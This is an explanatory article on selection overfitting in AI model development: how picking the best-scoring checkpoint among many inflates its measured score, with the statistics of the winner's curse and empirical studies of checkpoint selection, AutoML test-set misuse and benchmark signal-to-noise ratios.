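# Selection overfitting from repeated testing of checkpoints, and how development sets, locked release sets and blinded human comparisons guard against it

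## Checkpoints, test items and measured scores

Selection overfitting arises when developers choose among versions of an AI model by their scores on a test. Training produces many saved versions, and developers run them on the same questions and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually higher than the same version would earn on new questions, because part of the winner's lead came from luck with those particular questions. The problem is older than today's language models, but it matters a good deal to their developers, who must score many versions and choose one to release. The usual precautions are to keep some questions sealed until the choice is final, to correct the winning score for the number of versions tried, and to have people compare responses without knowing which version wrote them.

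### Where the candidates come from

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in small steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Developers can load any checkpoint and use it as a complete model.

A single training run can produce many checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a general model learns a task from worked examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and one at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 per run and 1,038 across 75 runs. Developers also repeat runs with different data, settings or random seeds, which adds more checkpoints. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained a small language model to play text-based household games with 15 recipes and compared 16 checkpoints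 from each, 240 in all, on 96 development games. The same checkpoint also behaves differently with a different prompt, so a candidate for selection may be a combination of checkpoint, prompt and settings.

Keeping the last checkpoint without scoring the earlier ones is sometimes a bad mistake, even though the last has had the most training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, trained controllers for a simulated humanoid robot and scored about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 attempts each. At closing a dishwasher, one method's success rate averaged 97.0% at each run's best checkpoint and 27.2% over the last five. A drop of 70 points is too large to be luck in 100 attempts, so the later training must have damaged the skill. Averaged over nine tasks, the gap between the best checkpoint and the last five was smaller, at 5.5 to 13.6 points depending on the method. That gap includes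 both real decline late in training and the luck of taking the highest of about 20 noisy scores.

In language models the decline is gentler, and it is harder to tell when it begins. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after about two passes through the training data, the validation loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts examples kept out of training) rose, judged quality did not improve, and the models became less good at following instructions. In the question-answering runs of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the loss was lowest after the first pass in 10 of 11 cases, yet the best success rate always came at the third pass or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate in those runs by 2.1 to 6.7 points. A stopping point that suits one project is therefore a poor guide to the next, and the checkpoint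 with the lowest loss may not be the best at the task, so developers have to score the checkpoints on the task itself. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) adds that comparing training methods at their best validation checkpoints is fairer, because a method that deteriorates late in training is then judged by its earlier, better version.

Keeping the last checkpoint is often a reasonable choice, even when scores differ visibly between checkpoints. Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints within a run. But when they picked checkpoints by accuracy on a validation set and tested them on separate items, the average gain over keeping the last one was 0.01 points across 60 mathematics runs, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

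### True score, measured score and standard error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that would have served equally well. A candidate's true score is the average it would get over that whole population, while its measured score is its average on the finite set the developers used. Only the measured score is observable, so *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, describes such a result as a noisy estimate.

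How noisy depends mostly on the number of items, and for right-or-wrong questions the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true score, written as a fraction. Each item earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For n independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

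standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since p is unknown, analysts use the measured score instead. For 86% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 0.0245, or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 81% to 91%. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) get the same 2.45 points for the same score and number of items by drawing 10,000 new samples from the 200 results and measuring how much the average varies.

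The square root makes precision expensive: four times as many items only halve the error, so 800 items would bring it down to 1.2 points. In the other direction it grows quickly. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes a training set-up that scores the model every three steps on 16 development questions, with one answer to each, and keeps the best checkpoint. At a true score of 86% the standard error on 16 questions is 8.7 points, and a single question is worth more than six. (The published results come from a separate, full test set, so the tiny set affects which checkpoint wins and not the final measurement.)

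Even a test with thousands of items may not show which of several consecutive checkpoints is best. In one question-answering run in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the last four checkpoints scored 53.2%, 53.2%, 52.7% and 53.9% on 3,000 questions, each with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 points. The fourth was selected because the rule was to take the highest score, but these scores alone give little reason to think it is the best of the four.

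The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which isn't true of many tests. Reading tests have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without it. Ignoring the grouping therefore makes the score look about three times as precise as it is.

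### Where the noise comes from

The first source of noise in a checkpoint's score is the choice of test items. A different 200 questions from the same population would have included more, or fewer, of the ones that checkpoint knows. The second source is that language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise.

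When the model answers each item once, the formula above already covers the variance from both the draw of items and the randomness of the answers. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The draw of items then contributes a variance of 1/12 per item and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6, which add up to 1/4, the value of p(1 − p) for a score of 50%. If the model answers every item twice and the developers average the two marks, the total variance falls by a third. Each further repeat helps less, and repeats can never remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the 1/12 from the draw of items remains; only adding items reduces both parts.

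Switching off the randomness in a model's answers does not reduce the total variance in a true-or-false version of Miller's example. A model that always gives its more likely answer is certain to get each item either right or wrong. This removes the prediction noise but raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous total.

Developers can easily overlook data noise because it does not show in a plot of scores during training. As Wang points out, every checkpoint on such a curve answers the same questions. If those questions happen to suit the model, the whole curve can be several points too high and still look smooth. The fluctuations that do show come partly from training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a science test varied across a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion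 parameters (weights), when training was nearly over.

Graders are the third source of error. A mathematics answer can be checked against a key, but an essay or a security analysis needs a judge, which is now often another language model and not perfectly consistent. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read comments from fans and inferred the rating each would give. Three runs over the same 11,020 cases produced identical ratings in 80.9% of cases, and nearly all the rest differed by a single point. Adding more items reduces the effect of this noise, but it does not reduce a consistent bias. *CESBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about cryptographic security, compares its AI judge with a human who saw neither the judge's marks nor the names of the models. The judge's marks were 2.3 points lower than the human's on one type of task, which could be chance, and 3.6 points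 higher on another, a statistically significant difference that a larger test would not remove.

### A running example

A team training an assistant might have 50 checkpoints, all with true scores close to 86%. The numbers follow a teaching case by Baygin and colleagues, in which 50 candidates are compared on one set of 200 items and another 200 are left unused.

The team can score checkpoints on a development set of 200 items as often as it likes, to guide training and choose a checkpoint. It uses a locked set of 200 other items to measure the chosen checkpoint after it has stopped making changes. It also has a set of prompts without an answer key, such as requests for advice or help with a letter, on which people compare the new assistant's responses with those of the current one.

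Real projects divide their items in much the same way. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the researchers chose checkpoint 100 because it scored higher than the last one, checkpoint 125, on a development set called Dev-150. They settled on it before scoring anything on a second set, Final-945, which they used only to report performance.

With a standard error of 2.5 points, the 50 development scores will scatter even if the checkpoints are all equally good. On average, about a third of them will land more than 2.5 points from 86%. The team will pick from the top scores, where the lucky checkpoints are. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

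### Three problems that look similar

In selection overfitting, the team chooses a checkpoint partly for its luck on the development items, so its measured score there exceeds its true score. Baygin and colleagues stress that this inflation appears even when nobody moves test items into the training file. The test results affect the model only through the team's decision to keep one set of weights and drop the others.

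Selection overfitting differs from contamination, in which test questions, often with their answers, get into the training data, for example through text collected from the web. The model can then recall answers it should have to work out. Both faults produce a score that falls on fresh items, so the drop alone does not show which one caused it. A search of the training data may reveal contamination, but it would not reveal the problem in the example above, where the winning score could be too high even if the training data contained no test items.

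A subtler practice is training on the test task, which means using material that resembles the test without containing any of it, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 models and found that, with the same amount of training compute, models released after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead disappeared after they trained every model further on the same task-relevant data.

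Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. On two other tests the newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but a lead appeared once the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. The newer models had more practice with that format. Their advantage is real and would hold on fresh multiple-choice items, so a locked set drawn from the same source would confirm it, but it is not a sign of greater general ability. Training on the test task can also overlap with selection, since some developers choose their training data by comparing the benchmark scores of different mixtures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count this as an implicit form of training on the test task, and it is also a selection among noisy results.

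Finally, a test may measure the wrong thing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and argues that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. If one of the team's 50 checkpoints has learned to guess when uncertain, it may score highest on the development set and do just as well on the locked set. Its true score on that test is higher, so the result is not due to sampling error, and using more items or fresh ones would not change it. The team would have to change how it marks the answers.

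## Why the best of many scores is too high

Each of the team's 50 development scores is an unbiased estimate of a checkpoint's true score, but the highest of them is too high on average. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true score of 86%, and each one's measured score is equally likely to be 84% or 88%, independently of the other. Over many repetitions, each measured score averages 86%, so neither is biased. But the team keeps the higher one, which is 84% only when both checkpoints score 84%. That happens one time in four. The other three times it is 88%, so the higher score averages 87%, one point above the true score.

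In general, if E stands for the average over repeated draws of test items,

E[highest measured score] ≥ highest E[measured score].

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applies this inequality to the decision whether to replace a model already in use. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains, and it holds because the maximum is a convex function. A lucky score for any candidate can raise the maximum, but an unlucky score for one candidate hardly lowers it because another candidate's score takes its place.

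The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of something worth the same to all of them, such as an oil lease, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) treats this auction and choosing a model by its validation score as the same calculation.

### How the excess grows with the number of candidates

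Let K candidates have the same true score, and let their measured scores have independent, normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors of the same size. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error, and

expected excess = standard error × m(K),

where m(K) is the average value of the largest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest draw is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability Φ(x)^K if Φ(x) is the probability for one draw. Averaging over that distribution gives m(K). Beyond the smallest K there is no neat formula, so the values come from numerical calculation. The last column below applies them to the team's standard error of 2.45 points.

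| Candidates K | m(K) | √(2 ln K) | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 8.0 |

The third column is a common shortcut, which Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn works only for large K. It estimates the height that only one draw out of K is expected to exceed. The chance that one draw exceeds x is less than e^(−x²/2), and setting K times this bound equal to 1 gives x = √(2 ln K). But the actual chance is much smaller than the bound. For K = 50 the shortcut gives 2.80, and on average only 0.13 draws out of 50 exceed that. The shortcut is therefore always too high, by 62% for 4 candidates, 24% for 50 and 15% for 1,000.

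The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 50 checkpoints to 1,000 adds about 2.5 points, while cutting the test from 200 items to 50 doubles the standard error, which adds 5.5. Lengthening the test therefore usually reduces the excess more than testing fewer checkpoints does.

The formula also assumes that every score is equally noisy. If some scores are noisier, they come out highest more often than the true quality of their checkpoints justifies. Arbuzov gives the extreme case of ten bidders, one of whom knows the exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about one time in 500. Similarly, a team that scored half its checkpoints on 50 items and half on 200 would tend to pick one scored on 50.

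### Fifty checkpoints on 200 items

For the team's 50 checkpoints, the formula gives an expected best score of 86 + 2.25 × 2.45, or 91.5%. Baygin and colleagues did the exact calculation for right-or-wrong items and got 91.2%. The exact figure is a little lower because 86% is closer to 100% than to 0%, which shortens the upper tail. The winning score would vary by only about a point from one repetition to the next, so under these assumptions it would almost certainly be well above 86%.

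In their worked illustration, the winning checkpoint scores 92.0% on the reused test and 86.0% on a "lockbox", their name for a locked set. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 92.0% is 88.0% to 95.5%, which excludes the true score. The interval is calculated correctly, but it accounts only for the luck of one checkpoint on 200 items, not for the team having chosen that checkpoint over 49 others.

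### Errors that the checkpoints share

Baygin and colleagues add that real candidates' scores are usually correlated. The team's checkpoints all answer the same 200 items, so if those items happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together. This correlation reduces the excess in the best score.

To see by how much, split each score's error into a shared part, which is the same for every checkpoint, and a separate part of its own. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation r, the shared part has a fraction r of the variance and the separate part has 1 − r. The shared part cannot change which checkpoint wins, and over repeated draws of items it averages zero. Only the separate part feeds the winner's curse, so

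expected excess = standard error × √(1 − r) × m(K).

With r = 0.9, the square root is 0.32, so the expected excess falls from 5.5 points to 1.7. The expected best score is then 87.7%.

The shared error still moves the winner's score up or down by a typical 2.3 points, and in nearly a quarter of repetitions the winner would score below its true level. High correlation makes the choice between checkpoints more reliable, but it does much less to make the winning score a reliable estimate of that level.

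A correlation of 0.9 is also harder to reach than it sounds. Two checkpoints disagree on an item when one gets it right and the other wrong, and for equally good checkpoints the expected share of such items is

d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

At a true score of 86%, two checkpoints with independent errors would disagree on 48 of the 200 items. With r = 0.5 they would disagree on 24, and with r = 0.9 on about 5. The team can count these items instead of estimating r, because the standard error times √(1 − r) equals √(d/2n), where n is the number of test items and d is the fraction on which the two checkpoints disagree.

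Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured agreement among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairs of models were right or wrong together on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. In an automated search over network designs on a second image test, the candidates agreed on 97.5% of images. Models with their average accuracy of 96.8% would agree on about 94% by chance, so the correlation is again only about 0.6. A correlation of that size removes a little over a third of the excess in the best score.

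Wang found across many tests of language models that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one score. Since that variance is 2(1 − r) times the variance of one score, the correlation r is about 0.5. The team's excess would then be 3.9 points.

The correlation r is not higher partly because the randomness in the models' answers is independent from one checkpoint to the next. So r cannot exceed the share of variance that comes from the draw of items, which was one third in Miller's example.

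This makes repeated answers useful in a way they are not when measuring one model. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The sampling of items contributed only about a sixth as much standard error to the difference between the runs as the randomness of the answers did. Averaging four answers per item would roughly halve the total standard error, and averaging 36 would cut it to about a quarter. The excess in the best score among similar checkpoints should fall in the same proportion, since it depends on the noise in their differences. Collecting 36 answers per item takes a lot of computing, but collecting four may well be worthwhile when new items are hard to write.

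### When some candidates really are better

So far all the candidates have been equally good, which makes the winner's whole lead an illusion. Usually some checkpoints are better than others, and then part of the lead is real. The fraction depends on how widely the true scores vary compared with the separate errors. With s² for the variance of the true scores and e² for the variance of the separate errors,

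reliability = s² / (s² + e²).

The denominator is the total variance of the measured scores among candidates tested on the same items. It excludes the error that all candidates share, which cancels when the team compares checkpoints.

Suppose the team looks at every checkpoint that scored 4 points above the average. Some of them are good and some were lucky. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the average true lead in that group is the reliability times 4 points, and the same fraction holds for a lead of any other size. The team picks its winner from the measured scores alone, so the fraction holds for the winner too. Hu and Tang derive the result in this form:

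winner's expected measured lead = √(s² + e²) × m(K)

winner's expected true lead = reliability × √(s² + e²) × m(K)

The rest of the measured lead is the excess. If all the candidates are equally good, s and the reliability are both zero, and the result reduces to the earlier formula.

If the team's 50 true scores vary around 86% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the reliability is 0.27 with independent errors and 0.79 with r = 0.9. The table compares these two cases with the earlier ones, using the normal approximation throughout.

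| True scores and errors | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score | Excess | Shortfall from the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent errors | 91.5 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Equal, r = 0.9 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Varying, independent errors | 92.5 | 87.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Varying, r = 0.9 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Real differences between the candidates make the excess smaller in both pairs of rows. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves this more generally. It splits the winner's score into a real advantage and a "selection premium" due to chance, and shows that differences in true quality can only reduce the bias, which is therefore largest when the candidates are equally good.

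Hu and Tang tested the reliability formula by having language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and scoring every version on 600 held-out items. They then split those items in two, picked the best version on one part and compared its lead over the average version on both parts. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted the fraction of the lead that was real with an average error of 0.064. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

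The formula's results were too optimistic where a few rewrites were very bad. Such candidates increase the variance of the true scores, which raises the calculated reliability, but they don't make the top candidates easier to tell apart. A few broken checkpoints in a training run would cause the same error, so the team should drop them before estimating reliability.

In Chang and colleagues' mathematics runs, choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy gained almost nothing over keeping the last one. Reliability was probably low, though the last checkpoint may also have usually been among the best.

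### A wrong choice and an inflated report

Selecting checkpoints by noisy scores can do two kinds of harm. The team may release a checkpoint that is worse than another it had available, or it may promise performance that the released checkpoint does not have. *Valuing Winners* separates these harms by comparing the winning score with two true scores. The winning score minus the winner's own true score is the inflation of the report. The winning score minus the best option's true score differs from that inflation by exactly the amount lost through choosing the wrong option.

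An inflated score and a poor choice of checkpoint need not occur together. When all 50 checkpoints are equally good, the reported score is 5.5 points too high, but the team loses nothing by its choice because no better checkpoint exists. When true scores vary and errors are independent, the reported score is 4.7 points too high, and the chosen checkpoint's true score is 1.6 points below that of the best one. Selection still helps in this case, because the chosen checkpoint is 1.8 points better than one picked at random.

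Trying more checkpoints is therefore not harmful in itself. Under the normal model, a larger K increases the real lead and the excess in the same proportion, so on average the winner has a higher true score, but its measured score overstates that true score by more. This holds only if the added checkpoints are as good on average as the others and nobody used earlier scores to produce them.

Hu and Tang saw both an overstated gain and a hidden loss when they ran GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, the validation score on 16 items rose by 38.8 points. That was about twice the 19.2-point gain on separate items, though the smaller gain was still well worth having. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, but the chosen version was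 actually 0.9 points worse.

Selection can inflate a result even when a team tests only one new checkpoint, because the rule "replace the model if the new one scores higher" favors lucky results. Suppose the new checkpoint is truly 2 points worse than the current model, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The new checkpoint will still score higher about one time in six. In those cases, the measured difference is too high by about 3 points on average, so the team believes that it has gained about 1 point on average when it has lost 2.

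Small gains are the most likely to be false. Sunaryono applied this rule to conventional prediction models on five collections of datasets and judged each accepted update on separate data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model, or worse. That share was 38% to 64% for updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, and 0% to 4% for those with a gain above 2 points. Sunaryono noticed this pattern only after designing the study, and the cut-offs would be different for tests of another size. The direction fits the theory, since the error in a small lead can easily be larger than the lead itself.

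### Benchmark noise and real differences between models

Comparing real differences with noise can also show which tests are worth using during development. In the study that tracked the science test over 30 checkpoints, Heineman and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for 30 benchmarks. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a training run, also divided by the average.

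They tested the ratio on a common way of choosing training data. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model, which works only if small and large models rank the datasets alike. Differences in the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the two rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. A noisy test can still be useful if the models' scores on it differ a lot, and even a very steady test doesn't help if the models all score the same.

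For models with a billion parameters trained on 25 different datasets, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 9.8 on MMLU, 2.0 on MBPP (short programming tasks) and 1.2 on GSM8K. These ratios look better than they are because the signal is a range, not a standard deviation. If 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only by normal noise, the range would still average 3.9 standard deviations. A ratio of 1.2 or 2.0 is therefore no evidence of real differences. On GSM8K, the ranking of much smaller models agreed with that of the billion-parameter models for 46% of pairs, about what chance would give.

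The Ai2 ratio does not measure how reliably a team can choose between checkpoints. Its signal comes from models trained on different data, and these may differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Its noise includes real changes in the model as training continues, which get in the way of comparing datasets but are what a team choosing a checkpoint hopes to find. Heineman and colleagues also distinguish their measure from the standard error due to a limited number of items.

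A longer test therefore does not always have a better ratio. Scores on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model, varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a test of school science. Changing the scoring method sometimes helped much more. When the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, rather than just whether its own answer was right, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP.

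The ratio also depends on the size of the models. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, it fell from 8.7 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 for models with 32 billion, as the scores bunched together. On a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 for models with 7 billion, presumably because the smaller models solved too few problems for their scores to differ much. A test that separated last year's models may therefore be of little use for comparing newer ones.

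Heineman and colleagues picked 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects for their high ratios. Together, these subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and improved the agreement between small and large models by 2.6 points. The method does find some bad material, since half of the 20 subjects known to contain many faulty questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But because the researchers chose the 16 subjects for their high measured ratios, part of the improvement in the ratio may itself be due to the winner's curse.

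## How large the inflation has been in practice

To measure selection inflation, researchers choose a candidate by its score on one set of items, then score it on a second set from the same source, where chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. In the studies below, the drop ranges from about a quarter of a percentage point to more than seven points.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

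Chang and colleagues measured the drop in their 75 fine-tuning runs, which covered 24 combinations of base model, task and training method. For each run, they randomly split the test items into two halves, with about 660 questions in each half for GSM8K, the most common test in the study. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, then calculated its lead over the run's last checkpoint on both the half used to pick it and the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and for 200 random splits, and averaged the results.

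They call this the matched-half method. The two halves are the same size and, on average, equally difficult, and the same two checkpoints answer both. The only systematic difference is that one half was used to choose the winner. Comparing a validation score with a benchmark score would be less informative, because the validation items might be easier.

The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one on the half of the items used to choose it (95% interval 0.92 to 1.80), but only 0.05 points better on the other half (−0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain was therefore luck. A team that used the same items to choose and report would have reported an improvement of more than a point, although keeping the last checkpoint would have worked about as well on average.

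Inflation was smaller for a rule that needs no answer key. The rule picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. It gained 0.28 points on the half used to choose the checkpoint and lost 0.03 on the other half. Inflation can occur without an answer key because a checkpoint that happens to agree with the majority on certain questions is also more likely to be right on those questions.

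Chang and colleagues also tested how much a larger validation set improves the choice of checkpoint, varying the number of validation items from 32 to about 310 for the 60 mathematics runs. The table gives the average gain over the last checkpoint, in points, on separate test items.

| Validation items | Highest accuracy | Most agreement | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
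| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

With 32 items, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy was probably slightly worse than keeping the last one. One item in 32 changes accuracy by about 3 points, nearly as much as the typical gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints, so the choice was close to random, and a random checkpoint tends to be worse than the last. Choosing by accuracy on the full set instead of 32 items improved the result by 0.32 points (interval 0.10 to 0.56). Choosing by lowest loss hardly improved with more data, because a larger sample only identifies the lowest-loss checkpoint more reliably, and that checkpoint is often not the most accurate.

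Two follow-up experiments gave similar results. In the first, Chang and colleagues fixed the whole procedure before training 12 new runs on commonsense questions. When they chose checkpoints by accuracy, using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points, but the gain over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. In the second, they used a new set of 1,024 validation questions for 12 of the GSM8K runs. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with a much wider interval, from −0.36 to 1.34.

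All three intervals for the gain over the last checkpoint include zero. Chang and colleagues call the question unresolved and warn against taking these results as proof that the two choices are equally good. In the main analysis, the average gain was positive in 9 of 19 configurations and negative in 10. Much of the uncertainty comes from these differences between configurations, so settling the question would take more kinds of training run, not just longer tests. The question matters little for a developer with similar runs, because the main interval makes an average gain or loss of more than about a third of a point unlikely.

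### A program that chose on its own test set

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found selection inflation in their own software and measured how much of its apparent success the inflation explained. The software, Orcetra, is an automated machine learning (AutoML) program that tries many kinds of prediction model on a table of data and returns the best. They compared it with two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 public datasets, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

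The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test items and reported the highest score, while the competing systems chose their models on training data and used the test items once. Orcetra also checked the time limit only between candidates and never interrupted a running one. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

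Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra now chose its model on validation items, a separate program enforced the time limit, and all three programs got equal shares of the machine. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. It beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62, margins that chance could easily produce.

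Misuse of the test set explains only a small part of this 25-point fall. On 104 datasets, Zhang and Zhao recorded what each selection rule would have reported from the same search, candidates and training data. Choosing on the test items gave Orcetra a win rate of 37.5%, and choosing on the validation items gave 32.7%, a difference of 4.8 points. When they took the model chosen on the validation items and retrained it on all the training data, as the other two programs do, the win rate rose to 40.4%. Data set aside to choose a model can still be used afterwards to train it.

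Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal computing time. FLAML, which had been slowed most by sharing the machine, went from winning on 11.2% of the datasets to 28.0%. But Zhang and Zhao reached this conclusion by elimination, and one of their earlier results doesn't fit it well. In a 30-second comparison with FLAML alone, the two programs used almost the same median time, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. They did not rerun that comparison with honest selection, so the test set may have had a larger effect there.

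Choosing on the test items raised accuracy by an average of only 0.27 points over 79 classification datasets. The gain was exactly zero on two thirds of them and 3.25 points on one. Even a small gain can change which program wins on many datasets, because the programs were often nearly tied. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals was 0.10 points.

A significance test did not reveal the inflation, because it cannot distinguish a better program from one whose scores are slightly too high on many datasets. The original result against FLAML had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵, which rules out chance as the reason Orcetra won so often. With 513 datasets, even a small consistent advantage becomes highly significant.

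### Why the measured bias was below the predicted bound

Before the rerun, Zhang and Zhao had estimated an upper bound of 1.30 points on the inflation by multiplying the standard error of a single score by √(2 ln K), with K = 40 candidates. The measured inflation of 0.27 points is about a fifth of that, but the two figures measure slightly different things.

The bound is the gap between the highest test score and the candidates' true score, which the calculation assumes is the same for all of them. The measurement is the gap between the highest test score and the test score of the model chosen using the validation items. If the candidates really were equally good, the two gaps would be the same on average. In practice some candidates are better than others, and choosing by validation score tends to pick a good one, so the measurement subtracts a higher score and comes out smaller.

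Part of the remaining gap comes from how the bound of 1.30 was calculated. It assumed 40 candidates, but the median search in the rerun tried 16. Using the exact multiplier m(K) for 16 candidates, 1.77 instead of 2.72, lowers the bound to about 0.85. The rest of the gap must come from the higher baseline and from errors that the candidates share. Zhang and Zhao emphasize the shared errors, but their data do not show how much each factor contributes.

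They also tracked the bias over the course of each search, using 58 datasets with complete records. It averaged 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80, although few searches lasted that long. They recommend using the bound only as a quick check. A lead smaller than the bound may be entirely due to selection, so only a larger lead clearly indicates a better program.

### When part of the gain is real

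In the fine-tuning runs, almost none of the selected checkpoint's lead remained on new items. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) found cases where a good part of the lead remained. The models predicted a person's emotion from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made while the person watched film clips. Each training run saved 80 checkpoints. The researchers first chose among five evenly spaced checkpoints, then among larger sets, and finally among all 80.

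They divided the clips into two groups, chose a checkpoint on one group, scored it on the other, and then swapped the groups. One design trained and tested the models on recordings from the same session, while the other tested them on clips from a different session with the same person. The table shows how much the score rose when they chose from 80 checkpoints instead of five. SEED, SEED-IV and SEED-V are three collections of recordings, with 15 or 16 participants each. The simple network is a multilayer perceptron.

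| Recordings and model | Rise on the clips used to choose | Rise on the other clips | 95% interval for the other clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, SEED, graph network | 6.24 | −1.24 | −2.67 to 0.26 |
| Same session, SEED, simple network | 1.96 | −0.16 | −0.66 to 0.39 |
| New session, SEED, graph network | 8.06 | 4.47 | 1.79 to 7.25 |
| New session, SEED, simple network | 5.14 | 4.20 | 1.81 to 7.16 |
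| New session, SEED-IV, graph network | 7.95 | 4.27 | 2.00 to 6.53 |
| New session, SEED-IV, simple network | 6.21 | 2.20 | −0.18 to 4.89 |
| New session, SEED-V, graph network | 9.08 | 2.75 | 0.79 to 4.78 |
| New session, SEED-V, simple network | 4.67 | 0.23 | −1.77 to 2.16 |

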